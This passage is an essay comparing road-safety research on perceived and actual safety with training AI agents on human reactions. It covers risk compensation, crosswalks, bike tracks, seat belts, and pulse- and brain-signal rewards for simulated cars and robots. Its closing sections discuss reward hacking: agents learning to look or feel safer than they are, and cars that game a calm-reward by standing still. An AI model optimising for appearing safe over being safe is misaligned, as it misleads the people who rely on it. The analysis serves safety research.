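None of the last three correlations is statistically significant. With only 13 places, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the 2020 figures are too imprecise to contradict the 0.77.

The only study in the table that used crashes found a weak correlation between crashes and drivers' ratings of danger, and the result is hard to interpret. The five places that drivers rated most dangerous had no recorded crashes. Watts and Quimby suggested that people may drive so carefully there that nothing happens, and that a low sense of danger may contribute to crashes elsewhere. If so, a frightening bend's clean record isn't evidence that the fear was needless. The same problem arises when a safety driver brakes early and no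 crash follows.

Starkey and Charlton mainly wanted to know whether being in control changes how dangerous a road feels. Thirteen people drove the route, 10 rode as passengers and 14 watched video of it. The drivers gave the lowest ratings, the viewers the highest, and the passengers were in between. The differences were significant at four places, all straight stretches with a clear view ahead. One of the four had the second-highest danger score on the route, because the road narrowed and had no shoulder. To explain their ratings, viewers named almost twice as many features as the people in the cars did, and only viewers commented on the car's position in its lane.

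Ratings from people who watch clips therefore aren't interchangeable with passengers' ratings as training data. The clip watchers in this study were more cautious and more observant. If that holds more widely, paying people to watch recordings may be better for safety than asking passengers how they felt, but it would make the agent somewhat timid on easy roads, where the groups differed most.

The Waikato researchers had also tested how road markings and barriers change risk ratings and speeds. The AA Research Foundation's summary, *How well do NZ drivers perceive risk?*, describes a 2015 experiment in which people chose a speed for filmed roads and then rated the risk. They rated roads with double yellow or wide centre lines as riskier than roads with a dashed white line, and chose lower speeds for them. Oncoming traffic made most roads feel riskier, but on roads divided by a wire rope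 barrier, ratings stayed low and speeds stayed steady however heavy the traffic was. A police car that happened to be at the roadside during filming raised ratings and lowered speeds much more than a "High Crash Area" sign did.

The risk ratings evidently reflected worries other than crashing, such as being fined. The painted lines show that a cheap change of cue can make people more careful, but we would need crash records to tell whether such changes reduce crashes.

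### Feeling safe in countries with more deaths

Comparing people's safety ratings with deaths is a harder test than comparing them with design scores. ESRA3, a 2023 survey of more than 37,000 people in 39 countries, asked road users how safe they feel on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Subjective Safety of Vulnerable Road Users from a European Perspective*, Furian, Kaiser and colleagues compared the answers with fatality rates in the 22 European countries. On average, people gave walking 7.5, cycling 6.4, motorcycling 5.9 and riding an e-scooter 5.7.

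Pedestrians and motorcyclists feel safer in countries where fewer of them die. The relationship is reversed for cyclists. People in the Netherlands and Denmark feel comparatively safe on a bicycle, although more cyclists die there per inhabitant. E-scooter riders show a similar pattern.

The fatality rates count deaths per inhabitant, not per kilometre cycled, so they don't show that Dutch cyclists are wrong to feel safe. Suppose people in one country cycle 1,000 km a year each, and one cyclist dies for every 100 million km. That makes 10 deaths per million inhabitants. In another country, people cycle only 100 km a year and three die per 100 million km, which makes 3 deaths per million inhabitants. Cyclists in the first country face a third of the danger per kilometre and are right to feel safer, yet their country has the higher death rate. Furian and colleagues attribute the pattern to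 the amount of cycling and to cycling culture. Their comparison can't separate the two, so the cyclists may be judging their own risk correctly, or habit may have made them complacent.

An engineer checking a reaction reward against harm has to make the same choice of denominator. If a robotaxi service doubles its trips and its injuries rise by half, each trip has become safer on average even though total injuries have gone up.

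### What passengers of automated cars respond to

Recent studies have collected enough ratings to train a model of perceived risk. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people simulated motorway scenes from an automated car. In each scene, the vehicle ahead braked hard, another vehicle cut in, or the automated car had to merge into dense traffic. After each six-second clip, viewers rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10, which produced 141,628 usable ratings.

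The researchers wanted to know how perceived risk rises and falls within a clip, which a single number doesn't reveal. They assumed that each scripted event $i$, such as a vehicle starting to brake at time $\tau_i$, adds a bump $k_i$ of known shape to the viewer's sense of risk $r(t)$. In simplified form,

$$r(t) = b(t) + \sum_i w_i\, k_i(t - \tau_i), \qquad \text{rating of a clip} \approx \max_{t \,\in\, \text{clip}} r(t)$$

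where $b(t)$ is a baseline. The shapes of the bumps came from a separate simulator experiment, in which people reported their sense of risk continuously with a handset. The ratings then determined the baseline and the size $w_i$ of each bump. Finally, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the resulting curve from the movements of the vehicles. On events that it had not seen in training, the network's typical error was about half a point. Two existing formulas for perceived risk were off by 1.6 and 2.1 points.

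The network predicted more risk when the car would have to brake harder to avoid a collision, when another vehicle was closer and when speeds were higher. The predictions depended more on signs of an approaching conflict, such as closing speed, while perceived risk was rising, and more on the remaining gap and the car's speed while it was falling. These are all reasonable signs of danger. A clip in which the car only followed another too closely scored more than 5 out of 10 for risk, so the tailgating policy might feel too unpleasant to its passengers to win on ratings.

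The ratings did not show how long the danger lasted, partly because the task wording focused on the most dangerous moment. A clip of close following and a clip of sudden braking had nearly the same peak, 5.4 and 5.1, but the average over the clip was 5.4 for the first and only 2.8 for the second. A reward based on the worst moment would score a car that follows too closely for an hour much the same as one that does it for a few seconds.

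Huang, Yang and Hu (2025), in *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk*, showed 20 drivers more than an hour of video from automated cars in real traffic. The drivers held down one of five keys to report the risk they felt. To predict these ratings, the model first gives each nearby vehicle or pedestrian a risk value. The value is high only if the object is on course to enter a zone around the car within four seconds, and it depends on the object's type, speed, distance and direction. Objects ahead count for more than those to the side, because drivers are more likely to see them. A neural network then combines these values with the car's movements and the type of road to predict the rating.

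Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 87.9%, but only on moments where most raters agreed. On the original test data, with ordinary training, the accuracy was 67.8%. About 17% of the labelled moments met the agreement requirement, and 85% of those were without risk. The highest risk category had just 15 moments, nine for training and six for testing, and the researchers generated artificial variants to balance the categories. The model's accuracy on serious danger is therefore based on very few real cases. The study by He and colleagues also excluded sequences of ratings that didn't fit the group's pattern. This filtering removes careless answers, but it may also remove ratings from a viewer who spotted something the others missed.

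Neither group tested its model against crashes, and He et al. state that they did not calibrate perceived risk against objective risk. Huang et al. deliberately give less weight in their model to objects that drivers tend to overlook. That is correct for predicting ratings, but using the model as a reward would train the car to give less weight to a cyclist coming up beside it than to one in front.

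### Would people give the same answer twice?

Charlton and colleagues showed participants some stretches of road twice without telling them. The two ratings of the same stretch differed by an average of 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Participants also consistently underrated poles and ditches.

Judgements about text are much less stable. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined a data set in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

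These inconsistencies seemed systematic, unlike the occasional random slips that a reward model can allow for, because the less consistent half of the annotators also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict on each request. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, which would mean that nearly one in five safety labels depends on who is on the panel.

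The 18.6% figure is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators did the rating, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine both, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%. The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it is based on how much a person's ratings vary among requests on the same theme. Someone who distinguishes mild requests from grave ones can therefore look inconsistent. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right. The result is good evidence that the choice of raters changes the safety labels, but weaker evidence that the stricter raters are better.

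In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty online workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, as annotators do for RLHF, and explained some of their choices on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases, they did not object. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces. In 21% of the cases, people justified the choice with details from the answer they had rejected. One worker, who had compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

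The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. In about a third of the cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so some memory of it remained. People may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Real annotation tools usually leave both answers on the screen. The participants' agreement with the data set's existing labels is a plainer sign of instability, at only 56% when chance would give 50%.

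Wu also trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, the models' accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point, which a developer would hardly notice. The average difference in score between the better and the worse answer shrank much faster, halving when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences left most of the signal intact, but reversing them on the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. People are most likely to waver over those close pairs, which would include two answers that differ only in a danger the judge has half noticed.

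## Crash records: what happens when roads and cars are made to feel safer

Researchers have compared crash records with road users' sense of safety to find out whether reassuring changes also protect people. In the Norwegian review *Subjective and Objective Safety*, Sørensen and Mosslemi (2009) considered 54 road safety measures that may affect pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users, and divided them into 125 more specific ones. They judged that 78 of the 125 improve both felt and actual safety, and that 25 improve one and worsen the other.

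This suggests that most changes that reassure people are also good for them, but the evidence behind the count is thin. Researchers had directly studied the effect on people's sense of safety for only 14 of the 54 measures, and indirectly for another 14. For the remaining 26, the reviewers relied on theory alone. The 25 conflicting measures also include some that feel dangerous but prevent injuries. All 125 measures were proposed in the hope of preventing harm, whereas the behaviours an agent tries out in training haven't been selected that way.

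### Painted pedestrian crossings

Many pedestrians ask for painted crossings because they expect them to be safer. In San Diego, Herms (1972) studied 400 intersections that each had one painted and one unpainted crossing over the main road. Evans (1991) reports in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 on the unpainted ones, killing 3. About three times as many people used the painted crossings, so the risk per person was roughly twice as high there.

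Herms blamed the San Diego figures on pedestrians' "lack of caution". The City of Jordan, Minnesota, still offers false security as one explanation on its web page for residents, *When is a crosswalk unsafe?* *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005), a Federal Highway Administration study by Charles Zegeer and colleagues, objects that Herms presented no data on how pedestrians behaved. San Diego's rules also favoured painting crossings that had many pedestrians, few gaps in the traffic and a history of crashes, so the painted crossings may have been more dangerous to begin with.

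Zegeer and colleagues matched 1,000 painted crossings in US cities with 1,000 similar unpainted ones. None had a traffic light or stop sign on the approach. In five years, the 2,000 sites had 229 collisions with pedestrians, an average of one per site every 44 years. Collisions happen so rarely that people who use such a crossing every day can't learn from experience whether the paint protects them.

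The painted crossings had 188 of the 229 collisions and about two thirds of the pedestrians, which again makes the risk per person a little over twice as high as at unpainted ones. But when the researchers allowed for traffic and road layout, the difference appeared only on roads with more than two lanes and more than 12,000 vehicles a day (15,000 if the road had a raised island in the middle). In an older study, collisions with pedestrians rose from 4 to 15 after Los Angeles County painted crossings at 89 intersections. The intersections that got worse were also busy, all with more than 10,900 vehicles a day.

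It is unclear how much of this is due to false security. A companion study observed streets in three states before and after crosswalks were painted. With the paint, pedestrians looked around slightly more before stepping out, and drivers slowed down by about 1 mph. The Federal Highway Administration takes this as evidence against the false-security explanation. But the study covered only streets with two or three lanes, where the crash comparison had also found no significant harm from paint. People may behave differently on wider roads.

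Wide roads also have a hazard that doesn't depend on carelessness. When a driver stops to let somebody cross, the stopped car is a sign to the pedestrian that it is safe to walk, but it can also keep the pedestrian and a driver in the next lane from seeing each other. Crashes of this type made up 33 of the 188 collisions on painted crossings and none of the 41 on unpainted ones.

Painted crosswalks may also attract people who are at greater risk. On multilane roads, 81% of the older adults and 76% of the young children in the study crossed at the painted sites. Some of them might otherwise have walked to the nearest traffic light. If so, making the crossings feel safer did harm by changing where people crossed, even if they crossed as carefully as before.

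### Danish bicycle tracks

A traditional Danish bicycle track has a kerb on each side, separating it from the cars and the pavement. *Impacts on Safety and Feeling of Safety of Cycling Infrastructure in Copenhagen* (Rasmussen and Rosenkilde, 2007) reports that 87% of cyclists felt secure on stretches of road with a track, compared with 62% in the city's traffic in general.

*Bicycle Tracks and Lanes* (Jensen, 2008) compared crashes before and after Copenhagen built bicycle tracks along 20.6 km of road. To estimate how many crashes would have happened without the tracks, Jensen adjusted the earlier count for the trend on 110 km of unchanged roads and for changes in traffic. A further check showed that the years before construction had not been unusually bad. This matters because crashes usually fall after an unusually bad period, even if nothing is built.

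Crashes were about 10% more frequent than expected and injuries 9%, though both estimates are only borderline statistically significant. At intersections, crashes and injuries both rose by 18%, which is significant. Both fell slightly between intersections. The tracks also greatly changed the kinds of crashes that occurred.

| Type of crash | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle hits a cyclist from behind | 164 | 57 |
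| Cyclist hits a parked vehicle | 78 | 46 |
| Left-turning cyclist | 85 | 47 |
| Right-turning motor vehicle and cyclist | 104 | 282 |
| Left-turning motor vehicle and cyclist | 119 | 161 |
| Cyclist hits another cyclist from behind | 20 | 44 |
| Crash with a passenger getting on or off a bus | 4 | 73 |

("Cyclist" here includes moped riders, who make up less than 5% of the traffic on the tracks.)

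The tracks protected cyclists from the cars behind them, but brought cyclists and turning cars together at the next junction. Pedestrian injuries were also 19% higher than expected. All of this could have happened without cyclists becoming careless. Where the city banned parking beside a new track, drivers parked in side streets instead, so more cars turned across the track. Injuries at junctions rose by 52% on these roads, compared with 15% where parking was still allowed.

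Cyclists apparently didn't notice which junctions were dangerous. In interviews just after a junction, they said they felt equally secure whether the cycle track had continued to the stop line or ended earlier. But injuries rose by 67% at junctions where the track continued to the stop line and cars had no separate turning lanes. Drivers in the New Zealand rating study also underrated the danger of intersections.

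The overall increase is easy to misread because cycling on these roads grew by 20%. Without the correction for traffic, injuries to cyclists rose by 15%, so injuries per kilometre cycled fell by about 4%, leaving each kilometre about as dangerous as before. Jensen still counts the result as a decline in safety because crashes normally grow more slowly than the number of cyclists. *Exploring factors influencing the strength of the safety-in-numbers effect* (Elvik, 2017) investigates this pattern. By Jensen's formula, 20% more cyclists should produce about 10% more crashes, and the 10% drop in car traffic should cancel roughly half of that. Injuries to cyclists therefore rose more than the formula predicts.

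Feeling safer probably did some good too. SINTEF's *Pedestrians' and cyclists' behaviours are greatly affected by their feelings* reports that perceived risk and worry together determine how people choose to travel. Rasmussen and Rosenkilde, who worked for the city's traffic department, argue that the health gains from extra cycling far outweigh the injuries.

More cycling is less likely to explain the results elsewhere in Denmark. In *Traffic safety on bicycle paths*, Agerholm, Caspersen and Lahrmann (2008) studied 46 stretches of road in western Denmark. Injury crashes involving cyclists, moped riders or pedestrians rose by 25%, and by 34% at intersections. The researchers saw no sign that cycling had increased, although they had bicycle counts for only a few of the roads. They also cite an earlier review of studies that found that bicycle paths at intersections raise the risk of an accident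 by about 20%, while users find them 20% more secure.

Copenhagen also paints the cyclists' route across some junctions blue. *Safety effects of blue cycle crossings* cites a survey in Portland, Oregon, in which 76% of cyclists thought the blue paint made the junctions safer and 1% thought it made them less safe. In Copenhagen, injuries fell by 22% at junctions with one blue crossing, but rose by 37% at junctions with two and by 138% at junctions with four. More cyclists and drivers also went through red lights at junctions with several blue crossings. Rasmussen and Rosenkilde think that a single crossing warns people of a particular conflict, and that the warning is lost when there is blue paint on every side. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known.

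### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Researchers who study streets can't easily rule out that engineers chose unusual places to change. An experiment in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. These brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance. From an analysis of earlier German crashes, researchers had predicted that antilock brakes would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes.

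Aschenbrenner and Biehl describe the experiment in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix (2006) summarises the results in a literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not significant. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and were more often in situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers offset the brakes' safety benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

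The same number of accidents can cause different amounts of harm. According to Evans, the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm, but by less than engineers had expected. The follow-up that Vrolix describes is less encouraging, because it found no difference in severity either.

Taxi drivers have a financial reason to hurry, so other drivers may respond less to antilock brakes. But in the United States, too, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded from several analyses that an increase in single-vehicle crashes had almost cancelled the advantage of antilock brakes. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis* (2006) found that antilock brakes and airbags had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them. It attributes this to drivers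 trading safety for quicker trips. That is a reasonable inference from crash data, but researchers observed the change in driving only in studies like the one in Munich.

Some disappointing crash results have nothing to do with how safe drivers feel. Vrolix describes an American study in which cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. This is probably because the cars behind had ordinary brakes and could not stop as quickly.

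### When Sweden changed sides

In 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Traffic deaths fell sharply, although experts had expected more crashes at first because drivers would have to unlearn their habits. The same thing happened in Iceland when it switched. Evidently people felt in danger and drove so carefully that the roads became safer.

In Sweden, the effect lasted about a year before accident rates returned to their earlier level. The whole country switched at once, leaving no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of drivers' nervousness from that of everything the authorities did to prepare them.

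Slippery roads are a more lasting example. Evans reports that the risk of death and serious injury is lower on slippery roads, and lower in winter than in summer, although the number of crashes may rise. Drivers can feel the danger through the steering wheel, so they slow down.

### How people use up a safety gain

Evans offers a simple way to compare such cases. If engineers expect a measure to reduce harm by a fraction $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ as long as nobody changes their behaviour, the reduction that actually occurs is

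$$\Delta S_{\text{act}} = (1 + f)\, \Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

where $f$ describes people's response. With $f = 0$, they keep the whole benefit, and with $f = -1$, they use up all of it. Below $-1$, the measure does harm. If antilock brakes should prevent 12% of severe crashes and $f = -0.5$, they prevent 6%.

The formula doesn't work for measures that only reassure. Paint doesn't stop cars, so its effect if nobody reacted to it, $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$, would be close to zero, and the formula would predict almost no change however people reacted. But the paint can change behaviour for better or worse. The formula fails in the same way for an agent that learns to look safer without becoming safer.

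The psychologist Klebelsberg proposed that safety improves when objective safety increases more than people's sense of safety, and declines when their sense of safety increases more. For example, clearing the view at a junction can cause more accidents if drivers respond by speeding up too much. The rule is useful as a warning but hard to test, because there is no common unit for how safe a junction feels and how safe it is.

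The economist Sam Peltzman treated drivers' response to safety devices as a rational choice. In a 1975 study, he concluded that the vehicle safety standards of the 1960s had not lowered the American road death rate, because a rise in pedestrian deaths had offset the fall in driver deaths. He reasoned that drivers trade safety against "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills, and choose more intensity when a safety device makes it less dangerous.

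Suppose a driver's risk of death is $p = ax$, where $x$ is driving intensity and $a$ depends on the car. A device halves $a$, and the driver responds by raising $x$ by 30%. The driver's risk then falls by 35% instead of 50%, so $f = -0.3$. The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so if the danger to them is also proportional to $x$, it rises by 30%. Peltzman's theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

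Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis does predict the size. It holds that people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. In the example, the driver would double $x$ and return to their original level of risk, with $f = -1$, while the danger to pedestrians doubled. In *Target Risk 2*, Wilde argues that seat belt laws, airbags and antilock brakes all fail because they don't change people's willingness to take risks.

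Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The switch made drivers perceive more risk than they would accept, so they took more care until they learned that the roads were no more dangerous than before. But any theory in which people respond to fear predicts the same thing. Driving on the right is no safer than driving on the left, so the switch created no lasting safety benefit for drivers to offset by taking less care.

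Ray Fuller, another psychologist, proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of driving steady, rather than the risk. Difficulty depends on how the demands of the road and the speed compare with the driver's ability. This would explain why people speed up when better brakes make driving easier. It also fits the New Zealand ratings, in which drivers reacted far more strongly to bends than to roadside poles.

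### Seat belts and the case against homeostasis

Seat belts are the strongest evidence against homeostasis. They reduce a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 40–50%, and people wearing them know they are safer. If people kept their risk constant, belt laws would not save car occupants' lives. But Evans found that deaths fell by about as much as the belts' effectiveness and the rise in their use would predict. He puts $f$ between $-0.1$ and $0.2$, so people kept at least nine tenths of the benefit. William Evans and John Graham studied American belt laws from 1975 to 1987 and found that deaths of car occupants fell by about 8%, again in line with predictions.

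Small experiments show some compensation. People who drove go-karts without a belt went faster after they put one on. In a Dutch study, drivers who didn't normally wear belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one. But a test-track study that Evans cites found no systematic change in speed.

Peltzman's concern about people outside the car has held up better. In US states where police could enforce belt laws only after stopping a driver for another offence, Evans and Graham found 14% more deaths among cyclists and 9% more among pedestrians. After Britain's belt law of 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. The statisticians who calculated the British figures warned that other causes might have contributed, and a later study found that adjusting for traffic volume removed part of the increase. The harm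 to outsiders is therefore uncertain, but if it is real, it is an example of the fourth condition under which a reaction reward fails, that the harm falls on someone other than the rater.

Risk homeostasis is also hard to test. Rune Elvik, who studied the safety-in-numbers effect, objects that Wilde doesn't say how to measure the level of risk people are willing to accept. Without an independent measurement, the theory can fit either result, because one can infer that the level stayed the same if a safety measure fails and changed if it succeeds.

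Long-term trends are weaker evidence against Wilde's claim than they may seem. Koornstra's *A general system approach to collective and individual risk in road safety* describes a steady decline in the fatality rate as societies improved their roads, vehicles and rules, even though people partly compensated, for example by driving faster. But Wilde's claim is about the accident rate that a population tolerates, which could stay constant while deaths per kilometre fell if people travelled further.

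Most researchers now ask when compensation occurs and how large it is. Vrolix lists conditions that Elvik and others have proposed. People are more likely to compensate if they notice the measure, if it prevents accidents instead of making them less severe, and if they gain something by changing their behaviour. Antilock brakes meet all three conditions, while steel beams inside car doors meet none, because most drivers don't know they are there. Airbags fit this pattern less well. They only make crashes less severe, yet American insurance claims became more frequent for many car models after they got airbags.

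It is still unclear how much people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks. The cycling blog I Bike TO reports that the researcher Kay Teschke disputes what Jensen's bicycle track study proves. Hoy et al. (2023) are still trying to separate changes in driving from differences between people who buy safety technology and those who don't. The evidence supports partial compensation for many measures and full compensation for a few, such as antilock brakes in taxis, but not a general law that people use up every safety gain.

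### From roads to trained agents

People react to the cues they notice, whether in a road, a car or an agent. When they feel safer, some take a different route, drive faster or pay less attention. Crash records therefore give a rough idea of how much harm a loss of vigilance might do. In the earlier example, training halved an agent's dangerous mistakes. A supervisor who responded like people wearing seat belts would still catch about 90% of the remaining mistakes, and accidents would halve. A supervisor who responded like the Munich taxi drivers would catch only 80%, and accidents would not fall at all.

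Elvik's conditions suggest that many users of trained agents will be more like the taxi drivers. Users can tell when an agent makes fewer mistakes, and checking it less saves them time and effort. This extrapolates from driving, and data on driver assistance systems can test it more directly.

Crash records can't show how far training will push the cues that make an agent feel safe. An engineer chooses a road layout, usually with crashes in mind, and it then stays the same for years. Training on people's reactions tries many variations and keeps those that people respond to best, so it is more likely to find combinations of cues that make an agent feel much safer than it is. The share of harmful measures in the Norwegian review therefore doesn't indicate how often such training will go wrong.

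If cyclists felt a little safer with each additional blue crossing, a city that repainted its junctions based only on cyclists' ratings would end up with four at every large junction, the number at which injuries more than doubled. Copenhagen's traffic department, which checked the injury records, recommends one per junction.

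## Training experiments with fear, brain signals and perceived-safety ratings

Copenhagen's cyclists apparently could not tell the dangerous junctions from the safer ones, but some dangers are easy to see, such as a wall directly in front of a car. Several research groups have trained simulated cars and robots on people's responses to visible dangers like this, and many of the agents learned faster or crashed less.

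### Training a car on drivers' pulse

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a simulated car partly on the fear responses of human drivers. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which makes each pulse in the fingertip smaller. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall. An ordinary collision penalty arrives only when the car crashes, so an earlier signal makes it easier for the learning algorithm to identify which of many actions caused the crash.

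Four licensed drivers, each with at least seven years' experience, steered a virtual car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes while a sensor on one finger measured their pulse. The researchers then trained a neural network for each driver, and one for all four together, to predict the size of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view in front of the car. The networks predicted small pulses close to walls and in tight turns. On footage not used in training, their typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. Random guesses had an error about 0.21 higher than the networks' on average.

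With such a network, the car could practise without a human driver. The reported results come from the network trained on a single driver, the one whose pulse was hardest to predict, but the other networks gave similar results. The car's reward at each step was

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\,\tilde{r}$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted pulse size, so that calm scenes earn more, and $r$ is an ordinary reward for the task. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, for pulse alone, to 1, for the task alone. The car had to keep its speed up, get far from its starting point or reach a goal. In all three tasks, a collision set $r$ to −10 and ended the run.

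Over ten training runs per setting, the car learned each task faster with a mixture of the two rewards than with either alone. A value of $\lambda$ around 0.25 worked well. When the pulse term dominated, the car soon avoided collisions, but it did so by barely moving.

McDuff and Kapoor measured caution by the length of a run, because only a collision ended a run early. A parked car would score very well on this measure, so the results at middle values of $\lambda$, where the car also earned more of the task reward, are better evidence of skill.

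The researchers also tried reducing the weight of the pulse term as training went on. It supplied the whole reward in the first run, half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. Runs lasted longer with this schedule than with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25, especially early in training, before the car had learned from its own collisions to avoid walls.

McDuff and Kapoor tested whether the network had only learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall. They replaced the pulse term with $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is that distance, and the car did worse. This was a weak test, because the formula already gives 0.95 at a distance of 3 and can never exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes between positions further out. They believe the network also captured context, such as the danger of turning at high speed. This explanation is speculative, because the only input they describe is camera frames, and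 a single frame doesn't show speed.

### Why standing still paid off

At $\lambda = 0$, the collision penalty had no weight, so this setting was the closest to a pure reaction reward. But the simulator still ended the run at every collision, so the car lost any reward for calm that it could have earned afterwards.

If standing still earns 0.8 points per step and a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, standing still forever is worth $0.8/(1 - 0.99) = 80$ points. A crash forfeits any points not yet earned. This deterrent depends on the simulator detecting every collision, not on anyone's pulse.

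With the same pulse data, subtracting 1 from the pulse term would turn a reward for calm into a penalty for fear, and training would then favour crashing. Standing still would lose 0.2 points per step, or 20 in total, while driving into a wall within ten steps would lose at most 10. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which behaviour scores best when all runs are equally long, but here a crash ends the run early. An engineer who penalises fear in such a simulator therefore needs a separate penalty for collisions.

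### Brain responses to a braking car

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, penalised a predicted brain response and added such a collision penalty. They recruited 32 people and analysed 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and followed a car that braked unexpectedly every few seconds, with another car close behind them. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the P3, a peak in brain activity about 300–500 milliseconds after a surprising event.

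The researchers classified the response to each braking event as strong or weak, using a threshold that split the events evenly. They then trained a small neural network to predict the class from short sequences of images that showed only the type of object at each pixel. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

At each training step, the simulated car lost up to one point, depending on the network's estimated probability of a strong response. It lost 100 points for a collision and one point for nearly stopping, which discouraged it from standing still as it had under the pulse reward. It was also rewarded for keeping a suitable following distance.

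The researchers trained five cars with each method and tested them in towns not used in training. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Human guidance during training | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
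| Reinforcement learning with a collision constraint | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| RLHF | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Brain-signal reward | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

For RLHF, three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about ten hours. The resulting reward model replaced the brain-signal network in otherwise identical training, so the RLHF cars also had the collision penalty.

The brain-signal reward had the highest average in both scenarios, but five cars per method are few for results that vary this much. If the figures after ± are standard deviations across the five cars, its lead over RLHF could easily be due to chance, and so could its lead over plain reinforcement learning on left turns. Chance is a much less likely explanation for its 63-point lead on emergency braking. The reported spreads should also be treated with some caution, because the paper gives a route completion of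 85 ± 43%, and percentages that average 85 cannot vary that much.

The best cars still crashed often. Zhuang and colleagues separately report the collision multiplier, which averaged 0.84 for the brain-signal cars on emergency braking. If a route ends at the first collision, as their definition of route completion implies, about 40% of those cars' routes ended in a collision, compared with about 50% for RLHF and 85% for plain reinforcement learning.

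It is also doubtful that the brain signal measures fear. In control sessions, a computer accelerated and braked while the participant only steered, and the brain response to the front car's braking was much weaker. The researchers interpret a larger P3 as a sign of greater mental effort. Passengers in a self-driving car don't make braking decisions either, so their recordings might produce a weaker warning than drivers' recordings.

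The researchers also discarded events when eye tracking showed the participant wasn't looking at the front car. This is a sensible way to get clean recordings of a brain response, but it also removes cases where someone overlooked the danger. The data are therefore of little use for estimating how often people's brains would miss it.

### Error signals from people watching robots

Another brain response, the error-related potential, occurs when people see something go wrong. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to carry an object past obstacles. They kept the reward for success and the penalty for collisions and added $\alpha(0.5 - p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that a person perceived an error and $\alpha$ is the weight of the brain signal.

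Without brain signals, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts and had 2.54 collisions on average. With a weight of $\alpha = 0.3$, success rose to 37% and collisions fell slightly to 2.41. The highest weight, 0.5, gave the fewest collisions, 1.86, but the lowest success rate, 14%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overcautious movement, which resembles the barely moving car. At the other three weights they tried, the arm succeeded more often than without brain signals but had more collisions. Collision counts varied too widely between attempts for these differences to be strong evidence, so the paper's claim that small to moderate weights reduce collisions has little support.

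Kim (2025) studied a similar task in a master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, and found that the highest of three weights for the brain signal worked best. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain signals at the default weight, 54% with a handcrafted reward for staying near an ideal path, and none with only the success reward and collision penalty. The two studies converted the brain signal into points differently, so their weights aren't comparable.

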